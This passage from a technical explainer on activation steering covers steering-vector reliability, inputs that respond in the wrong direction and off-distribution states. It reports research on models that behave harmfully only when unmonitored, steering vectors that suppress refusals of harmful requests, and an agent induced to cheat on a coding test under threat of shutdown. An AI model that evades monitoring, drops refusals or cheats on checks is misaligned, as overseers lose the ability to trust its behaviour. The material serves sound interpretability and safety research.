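Their experiments support a weaker conclusion. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, including formality and truthfulness. When they added a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector, the average difference in trait scores was 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below the usual cutoff of 0.2 for a negligible effect. Vectors from two different extraction methods also gave similar scores, even when their cosine similarity was −0.54. Both comparisons are between pairs of steered models, so the differences would also be small if neither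 vector had much effect on the trait.

The token scores did change. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector as long as the original changed them 85 to 105% as much as the original steering had. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that this change was smaller than the one from replacing the steering vector v with a random one, by a ratio of about 0.7. Geometry alone predicts that ratio. A random vector of the same length is nearly perpendicular to v, so it lies √2 times as far from v as the sum of v and the added vector does, and 1/√2 is 0.71. The added vectors therefore weren't inert in Qwen. The experiments show that several different vectors can get indistinguishable scores from a classifier that measures one trait, and most steering studies rely on such a score.

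### What would decide the meaning

Two vectors can have the same steering effect but give different readings when activations are projected onto them. The vectors (0.2, 0) and (0, −0.4) have the same effect on the behavior above, but the activation (3, 4) has a projection of 3 on the first direction and −4 on the second. The researcher can record the agent's activations on unsteered tasks and check which candidate separates approved deletions from pending ones, using kinds of tasks she didn't use to build it. This check isn't sufficient by itself, because a model may carry information that it never uses. To support the claim about meaning, a direction must both track the concept without steering and change behavior when the model is steered along it.

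She can also vary the features separately, as the reader did with the grading prompts. Her stories could cross approval with haste, so that half of the approved actions are hurried and half are not. If the approval part raises the deletion rate and the haste part doesn't, that result supports the direction's name.

Another approach is to look for effects that only the proposed meaning predicts. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets three conditions for a direction that represents a concept such as Paris. It must make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, a Tokyo direction must do the reverse, and random directions must do neither. In the case of the file-deleting agent, the permission vector should make it answer "yes" when asked whether the user has approved, and a vector for refused permission should push the answer toward "no". The dispute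 over vectors named after emotions depends on tests of this kind.

Changing the answer format can also reveal that a direction has been mislabeled. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares steering vectors with five norm-matched random vectors while varying how the model has to express its answer. The average effect was 4.9 on a standardized scale in the original format and zero when the answers were reversed. Testing only the original format would have shown a large effect, well beyond all five random controls, but not whether the vector was moving the model towards a meaning or towards a letter.

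## Does the direction work across inputs, prompts and models?

Suppose the researcher adds her permission vector and the average rate of unapproved deletions rises by 11 points. The rate might have risen by 11 points on every task, or it might have risen by 20 points on 70 of 100 tasks and fallen by 10 on the other 30, since (70 × 20 − 30 × 10)/100 = 11. In the second case, the vector makes the agent more careful on those 30 tasks. If the incident she is investigating resembles them, the average curve will mislead her about the vector's effect on it.

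This can happen because the gradient g in the first-order argument varies across inputs. The vector v = (0.6, 0.8) gave v · g = 0.4 in the earlier example, but it gives −1.0 on an input where g = (1, −2). Adding v then makes the behavior more likely on the first input and less likely on the second.

### Opposite changes that cancel

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, studied whether models mention a hint they used. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored it. A judge model checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. The researchers then steered the models towards mentioning it and compared each answer with the unsteered answer to the same question. The table shows the results for Gemma-3 12B on GPQA, a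 set of graduate-level science questions.

| Hint | Started mentioning it | Stopped mentioning it | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 22% | 16% | +6 |
| Metadata containing an answer | 19% | 15% | +4 |
| Information about the grader | 15% | 15% | +1 (rounded) |
| Improper insider tip | 28% | 9% | +18 |

In the third row, 30% of the answers switched, but the average hardly moved. These switches don't show that the vector had two real and opposite effects, because steering changes the wording of a long chain of reasoning, and almost any change in wording can make a mention of the hint appear or drop out. Steering with a random vector of the same length would measure how much switching disturbance alone causes.

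The difference between the two columns is more informative than either column alone. With the insider tip, about 38 answers switched one way and 12 the other, a gap that would almost never arise by chance. With the professor's opinion, about 31 switched one way and 22 the other, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in four.

Sampling noise can also make inputs appear to respond in the wrong direction. Suppose the permission vector raises the deletion rate from 18% to 37% on every task, and the researcher runs each task only ten times per dose. The rate will still appear to fall on about 11% of the tasks. She needs about 86 runs per dose to tell the two rates apart on one task, so classifying tasks individually takes a lot of compute.

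### Forty behaviors, one slope for each input

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) raised the question of how steering varies between inputs. They avoided sampling noise by reading the model's scores for two possible answers. Their 40 datasets came mostly from a collection of questions that a language model had written to test for particular traits. One dataset tests whether a model believes nobody is watching it. A typical question asks whether the model would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved", with "Yes" and "No" randomly assigned to the letters A and B.

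For each dataset, Tan and colleagues built a vector from 40% of the questions, set aside 10% for choosing a layer, and tested on the remaining half. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, where 1 adds the average difference between the contrasting activations. At each multiplier they recorded

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

Here y⁺ is the answer that shows the trait, y⁻ is the other answer, and a logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. The difference m equals the log-odds of choosing y⁺ over y⁻. Steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits m across the seven multipliers. If steerability is 2, raising the multiplier by 1 raises the log-odds by 2, which would increase the chance of the trait's answer from 50% to 88%. If the slope is negative, raising the multiplier makes the trait's answer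 less likely, and Tan and colleagues call such inputs anti-steerable.

Every behavior had a wide range of slopes, some of them negative. In several datasets, steering moved the model away from the trait on almost half of the inputs. We would expect about the same from a vector that was unrelated to the trait and merely favored one letter, since each letter stood for the trait half of the time.

The answer tokens explained much of the variation in many datasets. Steering worked better when the trait's answer was one particular letter or word, and the favored token differed from dataset to dataset. Tan and colleagues had balanced the tokens when they built the vectors, but this did not remove the effect. Correcting for the model's ordinary preference for a letter would not remove it either, because that preference affects how often the model picks the letter without steering, not how much steering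 changes its answers.

Suppose a vector's slope is +3 when "Yes" shows the trait and −1 when "No" does. The average is +1, so the vector seems to work. But each slope is the sum of a part that follows the trait (+1) and a part that follows the word (+2 for "Yes", −2 for "No"). The word has twice the influence of the trait, and steering moves half of the inputs the wrong way. In many datasets, however, the tokens left a large share of the variation unexplained.

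### Changed prompts

Tan and colleagues also tested each vector after adding a sentence to the system prompt or the user's message, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." Behaviors that were easy to steer with the ordinary prompt tended to be easy to steer with the changed ones. The rank correlation between steerability with the ordinary and changed prompts was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen, where 1 would mean the behaviors came in the same order.

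A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the effects, so it would be 1 even if every vector lost half of its effect. The vectors were weaker on average with the changed prompts, especially in Qwen. They also tended to carry over less well when the added sentence changed the model's unsteered behavior more, though this relationship was weak (correlations of −0.26 and −0.46). This is a concern for safety research because the failure under study often happens in a context that makes the model behave unusually.

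Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried to make steering more reliable by writing better training prompts. They built vectors for Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 of the datasets, using seven types of prompt made from different combinations of a prefilled answer, an instruction to show or avoid the trait, and five worked examples. The vectors from all seven types raised the trait on average, and no type was clearly the best. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test inputs, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

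The seven vectors for a single behavior often pointed in quite different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. Braun's thesis, which analyzes the same experiment in more detail, reports that the same behaviors nevertheless tended to be easy to steer across prompt types, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs. The questions that were easy to steer varied much more, and some pairs of prompt types were negatively correlated. Two researchers could therefore build vectors for the same trait, get similar average curves, and reach opposite conclusions about the same question. This is a serious problem for anyone using such a vector to explain one incident.

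### Predicting success from the training examples

Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a vector will steer. Neither requires any steered runs.

One is directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. If two pairs give the differences (10, 1) and (10, −1), their average is (10, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.995 with it. If the differences are (5, 8) and (5, −8), the second components cancel, so the average is (5, 0). The cosines are then only 0.53, and the average is about half as long as each difference. In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average, and in the least steerable they were more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset are about equally long, the average cosines are about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less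 than 0.25 in the least steerable. Even for behaviors that steer well, the differences are therefore far from sharing a single direction.

The other property is how well the two classes separate when projected onto the steering direction. Braun measures this with the discriminability index:

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √( ½(var⁺ + var⁻) )

If the two classes have means of 1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, then d′ = 4 and they hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, then d′ = 1, and a random example with the trait lies further along the direction than a random example without it only 76% of the time, assuming normal distributions.

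Both properties predicted larger average effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. The link to larger effects is partly a product of the method, because Braun added each vector at its natural length. Averaging differences that point in different directions gives a shorter vector, so datasets with scattered differences received a weaker push. The share of inputs that moved the wrong way is a fairer test, because shortening a vector doesn't change which way a small push moves an input.

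Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the result to six newer models and 38 datasets covering personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the average difference divided by the total variance within the two classes. The correlation was r = 0.76, and 0.74 after they controlled for either the dataset or the layer.

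They also built artificial activations with a known true direction and other features mixed in as noise. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated closely with how well the averaged vector recovered the true direction (rank correlation 0.91). This suggests that steering fails when the estimate of the direction is poor. But a real behavior may not have a single true direction, as the artificial data do by design. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) attributes 42% of the variation in its directions to concepts that take different forms in different contexts, which no single vector can represent. Filtering or reweighting the training prompts barely changed the vectors.

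*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses a different predictor, based on how well a concept lines up with the model's final step, which turns activations into token scores. Across 24 families of concepts, the predictor's correlation with the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.90 in each of three models. The measure suits concepts that a single word can express, so it may be less useful for behavior that unfolds over many tokens, such as an agent's decision to delete a folder.

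All of these results are correlations, and Braun points out that good agreement and good steering could have a common cause, such as a coherent representation of the behavior. The studies by Braun and by Bhattarai and Alhanai also use multiple-choice questions. Nguyen and colleagues studied free-form reasoning, where the effect of steering showed no relation to how well a classifier could detect mentions of the hint. That comparison covered only four GPQA hints, which is too few to settle the matter. Low agreement among the permission stories gives the researcher good reason to expect steering to work poorly, but even with high agreement she still needs to test each kind of task.

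### Vectors from a single example

A vector built from hundreds of pairs may steer well because its examples resemble the test questions, so building one from a single example is a harder test of whether it generalizes. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, a post about a paper by the same team, describes how to do this. The researchers choose a prompt and a target answer, then use gradient descent to adjust the vector until adding it makes the model likely to give that answer.

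They applied the method to a model from Poser, a collection of test models that Clymer and colleagues built in 2024. Some Poser models choose harmful actions only when the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring them. Investigators see only prompts on which these models behave well. Clymer and colleagues had tried a vector based on average differences. Both adding and subtracting it made the models choose harmful actions, so it didn't control the choice between harmful and harmless ones.

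The best single-example vector did much better. Adding it changed the model's choice on 93.4% of the prompts where the model normally behaved well. Subtracting it changed 83.4% of the model's harmful choices to harmless ones, but changed only 1.1% of its choices on prompts where it already behaved well. A vector that merely disrupted the model would not produce this pattern.

This vector was the best of many, so its scores are probably inflated, although the typical vector at the largest size also worked well. Results varied more in a second experiment, which used 24 single-example vectors to stop Gemma-2-2B from refusing harmful requests. The best succeeded on 96.9% of the test requests, but only three exceeded 70%. One training example can therefore be enough to find a direction that works on hundreds of inputs, but a researcher who tried one example and saw no effect would learn little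 about whether such a direction exists.

### Flawed training data

Language models often write the contrasting examples used to build steering vectors, and some of those examples will be wrong. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted the steering vectors' training data for six behaviors in three models. Steering mostly kept working until 10 to 20% of the data were corrupt. Beyond that, the effect depended on the kind of error.

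Replacing examples with random text did little harm. Swapping the labels of some pairs mainly shortened the vector. If a fraction f is swapped, the average difference shrinks to about 1 − 2f of its original length, which is 60% for f = 0.2 and 20% for f = 0.4. Anderson and colleagues had set the multiplier for the clean vector, so a shorter vector meant a lower dose. They note that adjusting the length would remove almost all the damage.

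Replacing examples with examples of a different behavior was worse, because it turned the vector towards that behavior. Steering then weakened the intended behavior and induced the other one. The researcher should worry most about this error, because haste could get into her permission vector this way, and adding more stories of the same kind wouldn't remove it. Anderson and colleagues reduced the damage by using an average that gives less weight to outlying examples, but this worked less consistently when the two behaviors had similar directions.

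### From one setting or model to another

Nguyen and colleagues also built vectors using one type of hint or set of questions and tested them on others. The effect depended mainly on where they used the vector, not where they built it. Across question sets, a transferred vector's effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the test setting's own vector there, but at only 0.22 with the transferred vector's effect in its original setting. Across hints, the figures were 0.87 and 0.11. The high correlations are partly an artifact, because both effects share the same questions and unsteered answers. When the researchers measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, these high correlations fell to 0.75 and 0.41.

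In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors built on two question sets had little or no effect on those sets but did work on GPQA. A vector that fails in one setting can therefore influence the behavior in another. The researchers steered each vector at a layer chosen for its own setting, so differences between layers may explain some of these patterns. No human checked their judge model.

Each model has its own activation space, so researchers can't move a vector directly from one model to another and have to repeat the procedure in the new model. Tan and colleagues found that behaviors ranked similarly by steerability in Llama and Qwen (a correlation of 0.769), so a behavior that is hard to steer in one model will probably be hard to steer in another. But steering may not work equally well in both. Only the largest of the three models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, Gemma-3 12B, responded reliably.

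In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three other methods of influencing models at run time on up to 36 models from 14 families. One method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the model's token probabilities at its final layer with those at an earlier one. On questions about common misconceptions, it raised accuracy from 26% to 32% in the original Llama 7B, which belongs to the family its inventors had tested, and it also helped Pythia 6.9B. Of the eight other models, five didn't change and three got worse. The effects of the other two methods, which compress examples of a task into a vector, also varied widely from model to model. An explanation of a failure that is based on steering a small open model therefore needs to be tested again in the model that failed.

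### A real "permission" vector

*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a single researcher's post, describes an experiment similar to the invented one. The researcher wrote 100 pairs of stories about an agent taking an authorized or an unauthorized action, and used them to build an authorization direction for Gemma-2-2B. In the test, the model has failed an impossible coding task seven times and faces shutdown if it fails again, but it can cheat. The prompts differed in the ways the model could cheat and in the wording about whether it had permission. The table shows some of the cheating rates, each from 100 runs, at coefficients of −0.1, 0 and +0.1 times the activation norm.

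| Way to cheat, and stated permission | −0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report to a web service, authorized | 20% | 65% | 72% |
| False report to a web service, unauthorized | 31% | 42% | 69% |
| Copying stored answers, authorized | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Copying stored answers, ambiguous | 12% | 4% | 7% |
| Setting a "verified" flag, authorized | 77% | 88% | 95% |
| Same, with a vector from new stories | 34% | 76% | 66% |
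| Writing a false database record, authorized | 7% | 12% | 7% |

The post reports that subtracting the direction cut cheating in seven of nine settings. Its full table has ten rows but only eight distinct settings, because two appear twice with different vectors. The direction worked in six of those eight. It had no clear effect on copying stored answers when permission was ambiguous, or on writing a false database record. A low starting rate doesn't fully explain the database result, because adding the direction could have raised cheating there and didn't.

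The two rows for the "verified" flag show how much the effect depends on the stories used to make the vector. One vector produced a steady rise, while the other produced a large drop when subtracted and a small drop when added. The unsteered rates also differ (88% and 76%) even though no vector is applied there, so differences between runs or in the grading may explain some of the smaller effects. A third vector, from another set of stories, had a cosine of 0.67 with the first but almost no effect, so similarity to a working vector didn't guarantee an effect.

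The same post reports steering the model with a vector for calm and confidence. When cheating meant setting the flag, the cheating rate was 4% at a coefficient of −0.15, 26% without steering and 44% at +0.15. When it meant copying stored answers, the rates were 0%, 46% and 8%. A researcher who tested only one task could therefore conclude that calm confidence promotes cheating or that it prevents it, depending on the task.

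This is weak evidence. It comes from one person working with one 2-billion-parameter model, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-written text. A single judge model graded the authorization results, and in a separate check two judges agreed only moderately about what counted as cheating. But the large effects are well beyond sampling error, and the variation between settings fits larger studies.

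### Testing the incident's own context

Researchers who claim that a direction influences a behavior need to state which inputs the claim covers. "The permission vector makes the agent delete files" means that the vector raises the average deletion rate over a certain set of tasks. In the experiment by Braun and colleagues, steering moved a third of inputs away from the target behavior, so anyone who assumed that the direction promoted the behavior in a particular case would be wrong about one time in three.

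To investigate last Tuesday's deletion, the researcher should therefore restart the agent from the transcript just before it wiped the client's folder, and resample its next steps without steering and at positive and negative doses. Suppose it deletes the folder in 40% of unsteered restarts. On her test tasks, α = −0.1 halved the deletion rate. If it does the same here, 82 runs at each dose will usually be enough to detect the drop to 20%.

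If the rate falls only to 38% with 200 runs at each dose, the 95% interval for the change runs from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 8, which rules out a halving. The direction may still have a modest influence in this context, but the curve from the test tasks doesn't explain this deletion.

The restart point affects the result. If the agent has already written "I will now delete the folder", it may delete the folder on nearly every run whatever she adds, while an earlier restart might show a clear effect. She should try several restart points and report the results for all of them. She should also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the client's name and the number of files. If the effect disappears when the client's name changes, she has found a quirk of one prompt, and describing it as the agent's general response to permission would be risky.

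A direction that has no effect on average can still matter in the incident, because opposite effects on different inputs may cancel out in the average, and a vector that fails in one setting may work in another. If other evidence points to such a direction, it can make sense to test it on the transcript. But an investigator who tries many directions on one transcript needs to correct for the number she tried.

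## When does steering push a model into states it never reaches unaided?

When the researcher adds a vector a fifth as long as the activation itself (α = +0.2), the file-deleting agent deletes files without approval in 61% of runs. If the agent's activations never lie that far along the permission direction in ordinary work, the 61% was measured in a state the model doesn't enter by itself. The influence claim still holds, because adding the vector does cause deletions. But the parts of the model that respond to such a large push may not be the parts that cause unapproved deletions in 18% of unsteered runs.

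### The natural range of a projection

To find the projection's natural range, she records it at every token of several hundred unsteered runs and takes the range that covers nearly all of the values, for example from the 1st to the 99th percentile. The runs should resemble the test tasks and include some failures. A range measured on calm, routine tasks would be too narrow for a task in which the user is pressing the agent to hurry.

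A steering dose that is a small fraction of the activation norm can be large compared with the activation's unsteered range along the steering direction. Suppose the norm is 100 and the activation's length is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions. The typical projection on any one direction is then 100/√4096, or about 1.6, so a dose of 10% of the norm moves the activation by about six times the typical projection. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so researchers have to measure the range for the direction they steer.

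Ordinary activations seem to fill only a small part of activation space. Many researchers picture this part as a manifold, a smooth curve or surface inside a larger space, like the surface of the Earth in three dimensions. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that steering moves an activation along a straight line that may cross the manifold at a few points, and that the model's output becomes less reliable as the activation gets further from the manifold. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) make a weaker claim: there may be no true smooth manifold, but a low-dimensional approximation is still useful for choosing interventions.

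### When each value is natural but the combination is not

Keeping an activation's projection within its natural range doesn't guarantee that the model would ever produce that activation unaided. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* for coordinate patching, which replaces some of the numbers in one activation with the corresponding numbers from another.

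Steering can produce an activation that never occurs naturally, even when its projection on the steering direction is no larger than the natural maximum. Suppose that activations have two numbers and that the natural ones fill a disk of radius r around the origin. Adding (r, 0) to the natural activation (0, r) gives (r, r), whose distance from the origin is √(r² + r²) = r√2, or about 1.41r. This point is outside the disk, although both numbers are within their natural ranges and the projection on the steering direction is r, the natural maximum.

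Grant and colleagues extend the proof to any number of dimensions. If the natural activations form a convex region (one with no dents or holes), some pair of them will produce an unnatural activation unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

They then measured how far three common interventions move activations in practice. The first was ordinary steering, which added a difference between average activations to the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The second replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them. The third, Boundless DAS, searches for directions along which swapping values between two inputs changes the answer in a predicted way. The researchers compared each set of altered activations with the natural ones it was supposed to imitate by computing the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points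 into the other. As a baseline, they measured the distance between two sets of natural activations.

All three interventions moved activations further from the natural set than this baseline. The result is qualitative, and it doesn't show that any conclusion from these methods is false. But some published experiments use extreme doses. Grant and colleagues cite work that multiplies feature values by up to 15.

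*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that if a researcher adds a random vector at every token of one prompt, the probability that the result exactly equals the model's activation on any other prompt is zero. The theorem covers realistically initialized models, and the paper extends it to trained ones. By this standard, even a tiny dose of a random vector produces a state that the model never reaches, though that state can still lie extremely close to the activations from many prompts. A researcher therefore needs to know how far the activation has moved and whether the model responds differently there.

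### A steep curve with no role in natural failures

Suppose an agent fails whenever

a + 2·max(0, b − 3) > 1

Here a and b are projections on two directions, and max(0, b − 3) is zero unless b exceeds 3. Many neural networks contain units with a threshold like this. Suppose a is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and b is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Without steering, b never exceeds 1, so the agent fails only when a is above 1, which happens in 16% of runs.

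The researcher doesn't know the formula. She suspects b and adds α to it:

| α added to b | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 33% | 73% | 98% |

b plays no part in any unsteered failure, despite the rise from 16% to 98%. If she set b to zero in every unsteered run that failed, all of them would still fail.

Controls for specificity don't reveal the problem. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 4 would typically change a and b by only about 4/64, or 0.06, which moves the failure rate by one or two percentage points. Adding 4 to b raises it by 57 points. The effect is specific to b, but it occurs only at values that b never reaches without steering.

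The table contains two warning signs. The curve is flat across the natural range, and subtracting b doesn't reduce failures, even though the 16% baseline leaves room for a drop. Testing only α = 0 and α = 4 would not reveal the first sign, and testing only positive doses would not reveal the second.

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they stimulate the brain with an electrode. The current can make thousands of neighboring cells fire together in a pattern the brain may never produce by itself. If the patient's hand twitches, we can conclude that the stimulated tissue can move the hand, but ordinary hand movements may start somewhere else.

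### Hidden pathways

Grant and colleagues use the term "hidden pathway" for any part of a network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behavior under an intervention. They call a departure from the natural region "pernicious" when it activates such a pathway or causes changes that the experiment doesn't detect. In one of their examples, an ordinary difference-of-averages vector causes a pernicious departure.

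In the example, an activation of four numbers feeds three units, and each unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. The network adds the three outputs and returns "A" if the total is positive. There are two kinds of A input and two kinds of B input. The researchers subtract the average B activation from the average A activation and add the difference to each B input.

| Input | Outputs of the three units | Total |
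|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, both kinds | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, steered | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, steered | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Steering turns both kinds of B into A, so a sweep that counted only answers would show complete success. It would miss that the same vector at the same dose works through different units on the two kinds. The first kind becomes A through the third unit, which no natural input activates, while the second becomes A through the first unit, which natural A inputs do use.

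As a check, Grant and colleagues moved the steered activations to the nearest point on the line between the two natural A activations. The network no longer answered A, and they conclude that the hidden pathway had caused the original effect. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both steered activations move to the midpoint of that line, where the total is zero. The check therefore also removes the effect on the second kind of B, which never depended on the third unit.

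A hidden pathway can also have consequences that the test prompts don't reveal. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and a signal from the surrounding context. The steered B input still gives A when that signal is 0.5, but it gives C when the signal is 0.9, and no unsteered input gives C at that level. An agent might therefore behave as intended in every test of a steering vector and then do something unexpected in an untested context.

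### Dormant directions in GPT-2

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already found a similar problem in a real language model in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They studied activation patching, in which a researcher records an activation while a model processes one input and inserts it while the model processes another. To patch along a single direction, they replaced only the activation's projection onto that direction.

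They illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input. It turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x), then computes the output as 0 times the first number, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The first number is disconnected, because it never affects the output. The second is dormant, because it is always zero on natural inputs but would change the output if it weren't. Only the third number carries x to the output.

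Suppose a researcher patches along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, taking the projection from x = 5 and inserting it at x = 1. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The disconnected number differed between the two inputs, the dormant number changed the output, and the third number stayed the same. From the output alone, the researcher could wrongly conclude that the network stores x along this direction.

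Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives some milk to someone. The model should complete the sentence with "Mary". They trained one direction in an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, to make the model prefer the wrong name by changing its information about the order of the names. They trained another direction in the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% would remove it.

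| What they replaced | Reduction in preference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, minus its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, minus its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

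Replacing the MLP's whole activation slightly increased the preference for the correct name, but it should have had a strong effect if the MLP stored the order of the names. Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction also eliminated most of its effect. The residual stream direction passed both tests. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so optimization can find a direction that changes the model's behavior even in a component that has learned nothing.

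Most steering is done in the residual stream, which is less prone to this problem. Every later layer reads from it, and Makelov and colleagues found no part of it that all later components ignore. But steering can push a model into states it never reaches unaided even without a disconnected direction, because the experimenter chooses the dose instead of taking it from another input. In the copying network, adding 2 to the dormant number turns an output of 1 into 5.

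The way a researcher builds a steering vector probably affects this risk. A dormant direction hardly varies between natural texts, so it should contribute little to a difference of average activations. Nothing similar keeps dormant directions out of a vector optimized to produce a target answer, like the single-example vectors. Averages have the advantage of coming from the activations themselves, though the hidden pathway in the three-unit example shows that they aren't completely safe.

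### When leaving the natural region does no harm

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that if changing a direction changes the output, this effect is a fact about how the network works. Natural activations will usually vary partly along disconnected directions, so they see no reason to call an effect false because it involves such a direction. They also doubt that the GPT-2 result is important, since intervening on the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers.

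They also argue that the test can reject a good direction. In the copying network, the direction (0, 0, 1) carries x. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and by their calculation, patching along this remainder from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But patching along a direction requires a vector of length one, and this remainder is shorter. When it is rescaled to length one, the output is 5 and the good direction passes. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because its remainder points the same way. The copying network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

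Grant and colleagues agree that leaving the natural region can be harmless. The clearest case is a change that the next step of the computation ignores, such as adding one of the vectors in Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that have no effect on any token's score. A change can also be harmless if a later layer uses only the sign of a number. Suppose the number is around 2 on short documents and around 6 on long ones. Inserting a 2 into the activation for a long document creates a combination that never otherwise occurs, but the output stays the same because both values are positive.

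Whether it matters that steering pushes activations outside their natural range depends on the claim. A company that subtracts a direction to stop an agent from cheating needs to know that the agent cheats less and keeps its other abilities, and it may not care whether the steered activations are natural. That evidence is enough for the influence claim, provided the claim states the doses. An effect that appears only outside the natural range doesn't support the involvement claim. For the meaning claim, the researcher needs to know that the model treats the direction the same way at the steering doses as at natural values.

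### Steering along a curve

If a model's natural activations lie on a curve, steering in a straight line will push them off it. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven possible answers form a loop in the order of the week. If the days were evenly spaced on a perfect circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only about a fifth of the radius from the center, far from any of the days.

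The researchers fitted a smooth curve through the averages and moved the model's activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbors, which they call "teleportation". Near the middle of the line, unrelated words were sometimes more probable than any day.

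They also measured how far the model's answer probabilities strayed from those it gives without steering, added up along each path. A lower score means a more natural path. Oozeer and colleagues later ran both methods on the same four tasks with the instruction-tuned version of the model. Their scores are on a different scale, so scores can only be compared within each study.

| Task | Original, straight line | Original, curve | Rerun, straight line | Rerun, curve |
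|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.1014 | 0.1011 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.1116 | 0.1152 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.0261 | 0.0232 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.1882 | 0.2076 |

In the original study, the curve was more natural by a factor of 2.8 on average, but in the rerun the two methods were about equal. Neither method steered the model strongly in the rerun. The target's final probability was only 5 to 14%, and on the weekday task the most probable next word was a weekday at only 4 to 5% of the steps. The steering may have been weak because the rerun changed only a 64-dimensional summary of the activation and left the rest as it was. Comparing how natural two paths are is not very informative if neither moves the model far towards its destination.

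Oozeer and colleagues also developed a method that learns the shape of the path from the model's outputs and replaces the whole activation. It gave the target a higher final probability than the other two methods did on every task, for example 20% against 5% on weekdays. Its paths were much more natural on weekdays (0.0085) and months (0.0456), but less natural on letters and ages. The advantage of curved paths is therefore well supported only for small sets of answers.

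A second result from Wurgaft and colleagues suggests that the curve matters to the model's computation. They searched for activations that would produce natural sequences of answer probabilities, and the ones they found lay closer to the fitted curve than a straight line did. For weekdays, R², which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.77 for these activations and 0.42 for the straight line.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a related distortion in a model whose predictions followed a bell curve centered on 300. Steering in a straight line moved the center to 500 but also made the curve much wider than the target. A researcher who measured only the average prediction would have missed the widening and concluded that the steering worked.

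All these concepts have a known order, and a single word can express each of them. Wurgaft and colleagues say they haven't tested more abstract concepts such as refusal and sycophancy, and nobody has mapped a comparable curve for blackmail or deleting files without permission. In sweeps on harmful behavior, a dip or peak at a middle dose could come from the straight line crossing a region between natural states. This is another possible cause of inverted-U curves, and it can occur while the text is still coherent.

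### Comparing a dose with natural activations

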